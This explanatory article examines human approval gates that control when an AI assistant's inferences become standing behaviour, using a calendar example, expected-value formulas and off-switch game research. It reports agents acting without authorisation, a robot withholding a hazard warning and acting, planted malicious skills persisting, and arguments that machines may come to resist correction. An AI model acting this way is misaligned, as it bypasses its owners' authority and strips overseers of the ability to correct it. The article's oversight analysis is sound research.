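# Human approval gates for turning a model's inferences into system behaviour, and how the gates are audited

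## What it means to promote a model's output into behaviour

A promotion gate controls whether a conclusion an AI system has reached by itself may change its later behaviour. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce many conclusions that nobody asked them to act on, such as a guess about what a user likes, a lesson from a failed task, a risk score or a proposed rule for sorting mail. Some are only shown on a screen, but others are stored in a memory, a configuration file or a training set and shape every later session. The issue has grown with agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and calendars and often keep notes between sessions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on 683 papers to survey agents that update themselves in this way.

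An assistant might have access to its owner's email and calendar. Over several weeks, the owner writes things like "Thursday or Friday, either works" and does not object when colleagues reschedule. From these messages, the assistant infers with 95 per cent confidence that its owner does not mind if it moves appointments without asking.

The system can now do one of three things. It can display the conclusion, for example as a line on a settings page, and keep asking before every change. It can act on the conclusion, so that the next time two meetings clash, the assistant moves one and the owner finds out from the calendar. Or it can propose the conclusion for approval, by asking the owner whether it may move appointments without asking in future, and change nothing until the owner answers. If the conclusion is wrong, displaying it briefly irritates the owner, but acting on it could lose them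 a hospital appointment that took six months to get. Whether 95 per cent is good enough therefore depends on how much harm a wrong move does compared with how much trouble a right one saves.

The example is close to existing designs. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that learns detailed rules from one user's behaviour. A model then condenses these rules into a short account of what the user intends and when they want help. The prompt for this last step tells the model to infer across several observations, to preserve exceptions, and not to mistake a recurring application or task for a preference. These instructions are sensible guidance for inference, but they don't cover whether the system may act on what the model infers.

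### The terms

The assistant's conclusion is a derived output, meaning something a model concluded or composed from its inputs rather than an instruction a person gave. If the owner had written "move my appointments whenever you need to", the assistant would have had nothing to infer. A derived output is display-only if people can read it but the system may not use it to decide what to do. Promotion is the step that allows a derived output to change the system's later behaviour. The output is a candidate between the proposal to promote it and the decision. The approver is the person whose decision the gate requires. Here that is the owner, but in a company it might be an engineer or a compliance officer.

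The scope of a promoted output is the users, tasks and period to which it may apply. Applying a conclusion to internal meetings until the end of the quarter is a different promotion from applying it to all appointments permanently, even if the model drew it from the same weeks of messages. An approver who sees the conclusion without its scope does not know what approval would permit.

*Workflow as Knowledge* (Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti, 2026) helps identify which outputs need this treatment by separating two operations. "Derive" is a deterministic computation over information the system already holds, such as whether two meetings overlap, and anyone can rerun and test it. "Infer" is a judgement by a language model, such as whether the owner would mind. If a model proposes new workflow steps, they remain candidates until validation, policy and review determine whether they become executable.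 A derived result can also depend on an inferred one, as when a list of "free" slots includes meetings the model judged to be movable. The paper proposes that the record keep this link visible. A record of which sources and steps produced an output is called provenance. The proposal is a conceptual model and has not yet been implemented.

Preferences need particular care. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes facts, which an agent reasons over as evidence, from preferences, which it applies as instructions. The conclusion about appointments starts as a fact about the owner ("has not objected so far") and becomes an instruction ("move things") with little change in wording.

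### The forms a promoted output can take

Chen and colleagues compare the places where a reusable output can sit by how long it persists, how easily people can inspect it, how much authority it carries, how widely it applies and how readily someone can reverse it. The same sentence can be a passing remark in one place and a policy in another. For the appointment case the comparison looks roughly like this:

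| Form | In the appointment case | How long it lasts | What withdrawal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | A note that the owner is relaxed about rescheduling | Across sessions, until it expires or someone deletes it | Deleting the note and finding any summaries that repeat it |
| Standing instruction | "Move appointments without asking", in text the model reads every session | Until someone edits the text | Editing one line, if the owner can see it |
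| Skill | A saved procedure that finds a clash, picks a new slot and writes to the guests | As long as it stays in the agent's library | Removing the skill and any later skills that imitate it |
| Routing rule | Rescheduling requests skip the owner and go straight to the calendar | For every matching request while the rule is on | Switching the rule off; completed changes stay in place |
| Threshold | The confidence the assistant needs before moving a meeting drops from 99 to 95 per cent | Until someone resets it | Restoring the old number, if anyone kept it |
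| Training data | Past reschedulings become examples of good behaviour for the next model | As long as that model, or one built on it, is in use | Going back to an earlier model or retraining |

Model output that exists for only a single call can still cause harm by triggering a payment or deletion that nobody can undo.

Withdrawal is also harder than it looks in the table, because agents build new things on old ones. In Chen and colleagues' EVOMAL experiment, researchers planted eight malicious skills in agents' libraries, let the agents imitate them in skills of their own, and then removed the originals. Five rounds later, an agent running on the model Qwen3 was still writing and storing skills with the planted pattern in 68 per cent of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rate returned to its baseline at once. The problem depends heavily on the model, but deleting the source may not be enough.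 A full rollback therefore withdraws a promoted output together with whatever the system later built on it.

### Permission to store and authority to influence

The most useful distinction in Chen and colleagues' survey is between permission to store something and what they call activation authority, the right of a stored item to influence a later decision or action. For example, a system may be allowed to remember that the owner seemed relaxed about Thursday without being allowed to change Friday's plans on that basis.

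In one account, an agent changes itself in four steps: propose, select, commit and reuse. After a task, one mechanism turns the record of what happened, plus any feedback, into a set of candidate updates. A selection rule picks one of them, or none. An update step then commits, revises, quarantines or ignores the chosen update. The agent reuses committed updates on later tasks, and the results feed the next round of proposals.

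Selection takes two inputs, and Chen and colleagues insist on keeping them apart. One is a score for how useful the update looks. The other is an authorisation condition: the safety evidence and permissions the system requires before it commits anything. A good score cannot make up for a missing permission. They back this with a small derivation. Suppose the rule picks candidates with probability proportional to a baseline weight times exp(βu), where u is the usefulness score and β sets how strongly the rule favours it. If r is a fixed measure of each candidate's risk, then

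dE[r]/dβ = Cov(r, u),

with both the expectation and the covariance taken over the candidates as the rule currently weights them. Leaning harder on usefulness raises expected risk exactly when the useful candidates tend to be the risky ones. This is an identity and does not establish how often real systems are in that position. The appointment assistant plausibly is: the more meetings it moves unasked, the more messages it saves its owner, and the more chances it has to move one that mattered.

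Chen and colleagues count an update as a promotion when it moves evidence from one episode into a more persistent, more general or more action-bearing role. They call a promotion safe only if the authorisation covers the new role, properties such as privacy and scope still hold in the new setting, and the promoted item can be traced back to its source. Counterevidence must also be kept, such as the one message in which the owner was annoyed about a moved lunch.

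Existing systems mostly do not keep storage and authority apart. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an example: a tool may confirm that a calendar slot is free, but that does not show that the user intends to book it. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but in one the user states the claim, and in the other it comes from a source that does not authorise the action, such as a tool's observation or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven ways of writing memories, most adapted from products such as Mem0 and Letta, on seven models.

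In 48 of the 49 combinations, the memory step gave at least some unauthorised claims more authority than their source allowed. On average, it upgraded 17.8 per cent of all unauthorised claims. It dropped 74 per cent of them and upgraded about two thirds of those it kept.

When a claim's source was removed, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3 per cent of cases and the matching permitted action in 49.4 per cent, so who had authorised what made almost no difference to their actions. Mentioning the source in the wording of the memory reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5 per cent, while a separate, correct authority label reduced them to 5.8 per cent. In a full pipeline, where a model had to predict the labels, forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 to none, and success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40 per cent.

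That is a strong result for labels, but a label based on who sent a message cannot by itself distinguish what people said from what a model inferred from it. The pipeline assigns a label by finding the message that best supports a memory and checking who sent it. The best supporting message for the appointment conclusion comes from the owner, so the label could well be "authorised" even though the owner never authorised anything.

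The same inflation occurs when the user did make a claim, but less firmly than the record suggests. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had users make claims to personal agents, then wiped the conversation and opened a new chat with only the agent's own notes. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 per cent of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6 per cent where it had not. Part of that gap may reflect selection, since an agent inclined to agree with a claim is probably also inclined to save it. But in a test on one model, a strong instruction against saving reduced reliance to the level of runs with no saved note, which suggests that the note itself increases reliance.

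Stored preferences can lead a system to decide for the user even when it performs no outward action. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) used 20 scenarios in which the user faced a choice between values, and counted the answers that told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. With neutral memory, at most 3 per cent of answers did so. With a planted preference in memory, the share rose to 95 per cent for a DeepSeek model, 80 per cent for Gemini and 38 per cent for GLM, while two other models stayed at 5 per cent or below. The user sees the advice but not the stored preference behind it.

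A note in a memory the model reads can affect the model's decisions, even if the settings page labels the note display-only. To make it display-only, a designer has to keep it out of the model's context or add a check outside the model that stops it from affecting decisions.

### Display and action as stages of automation

Engineers made this division long before language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, for example by automating most of the analysis while leaving the decision to a person.

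Reading the owner's messages is acquisition, and concluding that the owner is relaxed about rescheduling is analysis. If the system only displays the conclusion, a person reads it and makes the decision. To act on the conclusion, the system must also select a meeting to move and then move it, which are the other two stages. Promotion connects the second stage to the third and fourth in all future cases. This changes how much the system automates, even though it may look like one more line in a list of preferences.

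A model's confidence applies to its analysis, and a correct analysis can still be followed by an unacceptable decision. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores diagnosis and action separately in its framework for judging language models' advice in industrial plants. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend a step that breaks procedure or exceeds its authority. A model with an incomplete diagnosis may also rightly recommend holding or escalating. The framework sets three levels of authority: the model may only advise, may propose bounded actions for human approval, or may act within fixed limits. Authority can narrow during an episode, for example when sensor data deteriorate, but a model's assertion that a broader action is necessary cannot widen it. By that rule, the approver should see the appointment assistant's 95 per cent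 confidence, but that figure cannot replace the approval.

### Approving an act and approving a rule

If the assistant asks, "May I move Thursday's dentist appointment to Friday?" and the owner says yes, the owner has given action approval, which is permission for one act. That permission does not cover moving dentist appointments in general, let alone all appointments. Promotion requires asking the owner about the rule itself. *Workflow as Knowledge* also lists approval and promotion as separate elements, though it marks promotion as a tentative addition.

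Some designs try to separate the preferences users state from those a model infers from their choices when they write memories. *MAESTRO* (2026), which concerns booking agents, instructs the model that extracts preferences to store nothing when the agent has narrowed the options and the user merely picks one to proceed. A freely stated wish counts as a preference. If in doubt, the model must leave the preference list unchanged.

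Without such a rule, individual approvals, each of them genuine, can add up to a promotion that nobody decided on. *Always-On Agents* describes how a preference for fast checkout, reinforced over many routine exchanges, can become permission to skip confirmation on a purchase. The calendar's owner could likewise approve twenty moves in a row and then find that the assistant no longer asks.

A system can also ask the user directly about a general rule. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests agents that may ask about a "standing rule", which it defines as a long-term preference that fixes how the agent should act on a recurring decision across future tasks. The instructions tell the agent to weigh how much a question would try the user's patience against the errors that the answer would prevent. One question about a rule may replace dozens about single acts, but a careless answer then affects all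 of those acts.

This difference limits what anyone can infer from studies of human approvers, because most of the available data concern action approval, where a person says yes or no to one command, payment or message. An owner deciding about a dentist appointment on Thursday can check that day's calendar, but an owner deciding about a rule has to imagine future appointments and will probably not be watching when the rule first goes wrong. The catch rate, which is the share of bad proposals that an approver refuses, may therefore be quite different for rules than for single acts, even with the same approver.

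## When acting on a confident inference is worth the risk

To work out whether the appointment assistant's 95 per cent is enough, call the owner's gain from a correct conclusion B and the loss from a wrong one L, and measure both against leaving the conclusion display-only, which counts as zero. If the conclusion is right with probability q, acting on it brings qB − (1 − q)L on average. This is more than zero only if

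q > L/(L + B).

Suppose moving a meeting without asking saves the owner two minutes of messages, while a wrong move leads to 100 minutes of apologies and rebooking. The confidence threshold is then 100/102, or just over 98 per cent, so 95 per cent is too low. At 95 per cent, the average move would gain 1.9 minutes from the chance of being right and lose 5 from the chance of being wrong, a net loss of 3.1 minutes. If the gain and the loss were equal, any confidence above 50 per cent would be enough. For the hospital appointment that took six months to get, the loss L might be 10,000 minutes, which raises the threshold to 99.98 per cent.

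It is hard to verify that an assistant meets a threshold that high. To be 95 per cent sure that it errs less than once in 5,000 moves, a tester would have to watch about 15,000 moves without seeing a mistake. The derivation also assumes that q is the actual rate at which the model is right, which may differ from the confidence it reports.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes: the program acts or does not act, and the user wants the service or does not. Acting has the higher expected utility when the probability exceeds a threshold, p* = L/(L + B), where L is the harm of acting when the user did not want it and B is the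 benefit of acting when they did.

The utilities change with the circumstances, so the threshold does too. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

Horvitz then added the option of asking, which creates two thresholds. Suppose a question takes c of the user's time and attention, and the user always answers correctly. Asking is then worth qB − c on average. It is better than doing nothing if q > c/B, and better than acting if q < 1 − c/L. If a question takes the calendar's owner half a minute, the assistant should do nothing below 25 per cent, ask between 25 and 99.5 per cent, and act only above that, so at 95 per cent it should ask.

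LookOut could also take a smaller action when it had less information. If it could not work out the time of a proposed meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. A designer can do the same with a promotion by narrowing its scope. A rule that covers only internal meetings has a much smaller L than one that also covers dentist appointments, so it may pass its threshold at a confidence too low to justify the wider rule.

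Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied this reasoning to agents built on language models. Their agent drafts several questions, simulates the likely answers and estimates how much each question would improve its final choice. It asks the best question only if the average improvement exceeds a penalty representing the burden on the user. They compared it with agents that keep asking until their confidence passes a fixed threshold. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed threshold. Across all their tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The formula would predict this, since a confidence threshold that suits guessing animals is too low for diagnosing diseases.

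*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) later reported a contrary result. In tests with three GPT models, an agent with a fixed budget of interruptions per session earned 3.0 to 4.2 more reward points, at equal expected cost, than one with an adapted value-of-information rule. But the adapted rule asked whenever a question would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation by more than a set amount. It ignored how much harm a wrong interpretation would do, which is the main thing Dong and colleagues wanted to include, so the result is weak evidence against weighing the stakes. A budget still looks like a sensible guard against pestering people.

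### What a gate is worth

Approvers sometimes make mistakes, so the formula for a promotion gate has to include them. The calculation for asking assumed that the owner always answers correctly. Let p be the share of bad candidates among those that reach the gate, which is 1 − q if the assistant's confidence is accurate. Let d be the catch rate, f the false rejection rate and c the cost of one review.

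A refused candidate changes nothing, whether it was good or bad. An approved good candidate brings B, and this happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). An approved bad one costs L, with probability p(1 − d). The review costs c every time. Compared with display-only, the gate therefore gains

(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)L − c.

Automatic promotion, which lets every candidate through, brings (1 − p)B − pL. Subtracting that from the line above gives the gate's gain over automatic promotion:

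pdL − (1 − p)fB − c.

Here the gate earns the losses it prevents, minus the good candidates it wrongly blocks and the time it takes.

In the appointment example, 5 per cent of candidates are bad, L is 100 minutes, B is 2 minutes and a review takes half a minute. If the approver wrongly refuses 3 per cent of good candidates and catches 14 per cent of bad ones, the gate gains 0.7 − 0.057 − 0.5 = 0.143 minutes per candidate compared with automatic promotion. Compared with display-only, which never promotes anything, it loses 2.957 minutes per candidate (1.843 − 4.3 − 0.5 = −2.957). To beat display-only, the approver would have to catch more than about 73 per cent of bad candidates.

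The table gives the same calculation for other approvers.

| Approver | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Gain over automatic promotion (minutes) | Gain over display-only (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −3.60 |
| Catches few | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.14 | −2.96 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.05 | −2.05 |
| Catches most | 0.80 | 0.03 | 3.44 | 0.34 |
| Catches nearly all | 0.95 | 0.03 | 4.19 | 1.09 |
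| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 | 2.60 | −0.50 |

Approving candidates by coin flip saves more than an hour per sixty candidates compared with promoting them all automatically. Promoting a candidate loses 3.1 minutes on average, so even random refusals save time. An organisation that defends its gate by comparing it with no gate may therefore be claiming very little. If the candidates are too unreliable to promote automatically, the relevant comparison is with display-only.

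If fewer than about 2 per cent of candidates are bad, automatic promotion beats display-only, and the gate has to beat automatic promotion instead. The gate has its best chance exactly where the two alternatives are equally good, at p = B/(L + B). Its gain there is

(d − f) × LB/(L + B) − c.

A gate can therefore be the best of the three options only if d − f is greater than c(1/B + 1/L), which is about 0.26 with the appointment figures. For the approver who catches 14 per cent of bad candidates and wrongly refuses 3 per cent of good ones, d − f is 0.11, so that gate is never the best choice, whatever share of candidates is bad. An approver who catches 90 per cent, with the same rate of false rejections, is worth having when between about 0.6 and 12 per cent of candidates are bad.

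An approver's value depends on how much more often they refuse bad candidates than good ones, and only experiments can show how large that difference is for real people. A low false rejection rate alone doesn't show that an approver is good, since someone who approves everything has a rate of zero.

### When one approval covers many uses

These figures are for approvals that cover a single move, but a promoted rule applies repeatedly. If each of n uses brings a benefit of B when the rule is right and a loss of L when it is wrong, the threshold is nL/(nL + nB). This simplifies to L/(L + B), the threshold for a single use, so reuse alone is no reason to require more confidence.

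It does reduce the review time per use to c/n, because the owner reviews only once. With fifty uses, the catch rate the gate needs to beat display-only falls from 73 to 63 per cent. It would fall no lower if the review took no time, because most of the time lost to a poor gate comes from the bad rules it lets through. Compared with display-only, the approver who catches 14 per cent loses three minutes over a single use and about two hours over fifty.

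The time saved is better spent on a more careful review. Ten minutes is too long to review a single act that brings a two-minute benefit, but if ten minutes spent reviewing a rule raises the catch rate to 95 per cent, the owner comes out about 70 minutes ahead of display-only over fifty uses. This is the best economic argument for asking people about rules rather than single acts, but it holds only if reviewers spend the full ten minutes.

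The assistant's 95 per cent can also mean two different things. The assistant may be 95 per cent sure that the owner never minds, or certain that the owner doesn't mind for 95 per cent of appointments but minds a great deal for the rest. Automatic promotion does the same harm on average in both cases, but the approver's task is very different. If the rule is wrong altogether, one refusal prevents fifty bad moves, whereas if it has exceptions, the approver has to think of them and exclude them from its scope, or accept two or three bad moves in every fifty. The approver can't work out which task they have from a proposal that gives only "95 per cent".

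Gains and losses do not always grow together. If the owner notices the first wrong move and switches the rule off, a bad rule loses only 100 minutes in total, while a good one can bring 100 minutes of benefit over fifty uses. The confidence threshold for acting then drops to 50 per cent, so fast discovery makes it reasonable to try things. If nobody notices the errors and a wrong rule runs for all fifty uses, the threshold is 98 per cent. If that rule also leads the assistant to learn three others that do equal damage, the loss is four times as large and the threshold rises to 99.5 per cent.

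Two features of self-updating agents make hidden errors likely. Chen and colleagues point out that each update an agent selects can change which candidates appear in later rounds and how much evidence appears against them. In the calendar example, once the assistant moves meetings on its own, the owner stops writing messages that might have revealed a limit, and the assistant may treat the silence as agreement. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which experience from harmless tasks made web-based and embodied agents less safe, so safety can decline even without a bad source. A designer who bases a threshold on the visible harm from one mistake will set it too low in such a system.

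### Why uncertainty favours deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses when a robot whose goal is to benefit a person has reason to let that person switch it off. The robot can carry out a proposed action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. The person knows the action's utility to them, U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

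If the robot decides alone, it can expect at best the larger of E[U], the average value of acting, and zero, the value of switching off. If it waits, and the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, it can expect the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than it can expect from deciding alone, and it is strictly more whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

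With the appointment figures, at 95 per cent confidence, waiting for the person's decision gains 1.9 minutes, while the best unaided choice is to do nothing, which gains zero. At 99 per cent, waiting gains 1.98 minutes and acting alone gains 0.98. The advantage of waiting shrinks as confidence grows and disappears only at certainty. The person's decision is information about what the person wants and, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a familiar theorem holds that free information never has negative value to a rational decision-maker.

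The argument needs a person who decides well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a large red off switch in front of the child would be irresponsible. To see how errors change the result, they assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait is then

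Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of utility U, π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should wait for the person's decision if it is very uncertain and the person is discerning, but not if it has a strong expectation and the person overrules it more or less at random. If the person's decision is unrelated to U, waiting is never better than choosing the better of acting and switching off. Likewise, in the gate formula, an approver whose catch rate equals their false rejection rate adds nothing that the designer could not get without one.

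The original off-switch game, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assumes "noisily rational" people, who make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Under its formula, a person has more than a 50 per cent chance of stopping any harmful action, so the model cannot represent an approver who clicks "yes" out of habit and catches only 14 per cent of bad candidates. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes this restriction by giving the person separate error rates for good and bad actions, and in this version a robot can have good reason not to ask the person. The paper's expected value for letting the person decide is the same as the formula for a gate's gain over display-only, except that it subtracts nothing for the review itself.

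A system that is too unsure of what people want cannot pick out useful proposals, so a designer cannot make it safe simply by making it doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an overconfident robot was hard to correct and an underconfident one was useless. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

### When the person knows less than the system

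The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything that matters about the action, but an approver often does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave the person and the AI each only some of the relevant information, and found that even a perfectly rational person should sometimes not make the final decision.

In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the machine. If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version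 1.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75.

In this example, the assistant never tells the user which code it has. If it did, the user could approve exactly the two good combinations and the average would rise to 2, so the example is not a general argument against gates. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other side can safely make the decision alone. The approver at a promotion gate therefore needs to see the evidence behind the candidate, and a bare request for permission may be worse than no request. However, Garber and colleagues also construct cases where a somewhat better informed person, or a restricted channel for messages, makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

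A request for approval can itself give the operator information. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that plans to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard. A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so the expected value is +49 and she would allow it. The robot's sensors have detected a broken bracket. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot expects her to approve anyway, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If both sides had agreed that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the request would have warned her and she would have stopped the grab.

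Many approval gates are designed to send every candidate to the approver in the same form, so an approver who has seen a hundred harmless requests can't tell from receiving another one whether it is risky. If a gate has to cover everything, the proposal itself has to include the warning, for example in a line stating the evidence the system found against it.

### A gate that does not depend on doubt

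*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists three assumptions behind the off-switch result (a single round, a rational person and free feedback) and says that small changes to any of them can produce a machine that resists correction. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a machine learns what a person wants by working with them. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the off-switch game is a special case in which the person always examines a request, a condition that matters for any gate. In the wider game, the person may also simply trust the machine, and the machine learns from rewards when to ask and when to act.

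Uncertainty is also a poor basis for a lasting gate, because a system that asks only when it is unsure will ask less as it learns more. Critics of the off-switch approach call the end of this process fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned all it can from watching people, it has no further reason to defer to them. If it is still wrong about them at that point, nobody gets a chance to correct it. After another year of messages, the calendar assistant's confidence might reach 99.9 per cent. A rule that triggers questions only below 99.5 per cent would then stop producing them, whether or not the owner had ever agreed to anything.

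The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, which announced Ryan Carey's reply to the off-switch game, argues for weaker assumptions. A system's obedience to a shutdown command should depend on one small, verified component working correctly, and not on the system having the right beliefs about human values. The same reasoning favours a promotion gate in ordinary code outside the model. Such a gate requires approval however confident the model becomes, and an engineer can test it without knowing what the model believes. Some of the approval requests will be unnecessary.

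### Predicted approval and given approval

A system might be able to work out for itself what the person would approve. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed something close to this, called approval-directed agents. For each available action, such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate the action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Most designs for advanced agents instead give the agent a goal and let it find the means.

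An approval-directed agent's failures should be easier to spot than those of an agent with a slightly wrong goal, which may hide its mistakes so that it can keep pursuing the goal. If the overseer is merely careless, the approval-directed agent should become careless too. People can also correct the approval-directed agent's design as they go along, because it will accept any change to its reasoning that the overseer would approve of.

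A prediction of the owner's approval is itself an inference. "The owner would approve of moving this meeting" is drawn from the same messages as "the owner doesn't mind", so any misreading of those messages will affect both. Suppose the assistant replaces the owner's review with its own forecast of that review. It forecasts a "yes" for every candidate it rates at 95 per cent, so it refuses none of them. The catch rate and the false rejection rate are both zero, and the candidates are promoted just as they would be without a review. Predicted approval can work as a filter only if the forecast draws on something that the first inference missed.

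In Christiano's bridge example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent drives across, because crossing is 99 per cent likely to be the best action. This scale gives a small, unnecessary detour the same 0 as a fatal fall. To fix this, the overseer has to rate actions by how good or bad their consequences are. Similarly, an assistant that learns from a history of "yes" and "no" clicks can learn how often its owner agrees without learning how much harm a wrong guess would do.

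A person's actual approval differs from a forecast of it in two ways. It can reflect facts the system never had, such as how long the owner waited for the hospital appointment. It is also given by a particular person at a particular time, so others can check it later. Forecasts are still useful for deciding which candidates to show people.

### Does confidence confer authority?

All the calculations so far assume that an inference should be promoted if the odds are good enough. A different objection is that good odds do not entitle the system to promote it. Chen and colleagues base their distinction between usefulness and authorisation on this objection.

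*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from automated fact-checking in which a panel of three language models judged the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence generally refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The task's rules provided the verdict "conflicting" for such cases, but the panel returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. The panel picked a side in 18.7 per cent of the 150 claims that the benchmark labelled as conflicting.

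Judge models can pick a side even when they are able to recognise that the evidence conflicts. When Xu asked two other judge models, in a fresh context, whether the evidence was two-sided, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. Filtering verdicts by confidence left many of these errors in place. Xu therefore separates producing a verdict from deciding whether it may be released, and gives that decision to a separate controller. The benchmark's labels for conflicting evidence have not been independently validated, so the rates are uncertain. The reason for the separation does not depend on the rates, because the task's rules did not allow a verdict of "refuted" on mixed evidence, however confident the model was.

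An expected-value calculation can account for permission by adding the owner's upset at unauthorised moves to L, but someone still has to estimate that upset. B and L describe what matters to the owner, and the system's estimates of them are also derived outputs. An owner may regard every unasked change as a loss, even a convenient one, because they want to be able to trust their calendar. Some of the loss may also fall on other people, such as the colleague who arranged childcare around the original time. If the system estimates B and L itself, errors in those estimates can make almost any promotion seem justified.

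The stronger reply is that refusing to promote a rule also has a downside. If the appointment rule is really 99.5 per cent accurate, keeping it display-only loses the owner about one and a half minutes per move, or 75 minutes over fifty moves. People can also misjudge their own interests. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot that infers the person's preferences and acts on them can do better than one that obeys every order.

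The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that determined the person's preferences from the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. The appointment assistant's likely weakness is missing features, since it sees times, guests and replies but has no field showing that an appointment took six months to get. Milli and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each order is the best choice under the preferences it would infer from that order. If it often is not, the robot's model probably lacks something, and the robot goes on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders,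 but should err on the side of obedience for now.

The conflict between benefit and authority becomes much smaller when people can delegate in advance. An owner might write, "Move internal meetings without asking if you are at least 99 per cent sure I won't mind." The system's confidence then affects what it may do, because the owner has said that it should. Horvitz's LookOut worked this way in 1999. Users could set the two thresholds for asking and acting, or enter the utilities from which the program calculated them. Confidence can therefore help confer authority, but only as a condition in a grant made by a person.

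Delegation has to come from the person. A model's conclusion that "the owner would surely want to delegate this" is itself an inference that needs approval, however likely it is to be true. The person also has to understand what they are handing over. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that AI systems ask for approval before any consequential action, and that approval require more than pressing "OK". The person would have to understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits, and the system might need to teach them the background and quiz them on it. The speaker conceded that this would slow things down, that there would be pressure to drop it, and that regulators might use it to block useful work. The delay does look prohibitive for single acts. For a standing rule, the ten-minute review in the appointment example is roughly what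 the speaker had in mind, and if it works, it saves as much time as it took within fifty uses.

A 99 per cent condition also depends on where the number comes from. If the vendor replaces the model, "99 per cent sure" may cover different meetings from those the owner had in mind, even though nobody has edited the instruction.

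## Whether a model's confidence predicts that it is right

Two models with the same stated confidence can be right at quite different rates. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on reading values from images of charts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro both had an average stated confidence of about 98 per cent, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 84 per cent. Anthropic's Fable 5 was right as often as GPT-5.6-sol, though its average stated confidence was only 89 per cent.

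A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the rate at which it is right. Of all the conclusions it gives 80 per cent, 80 per cent should be true, and the same should hold at every other level:

P(right | stated confidence = c) = c.

Testers check this by grouping a model's answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. These are invented results for 1,000 inferences by an appointment assistant:

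| Stated confidence | Inferences | Right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 156 | 52% |
| 70% | 400 | 288 | 72% |
| 90% | 200 | 182 | 91% |
| 99% | 100 | 83 | 83% |

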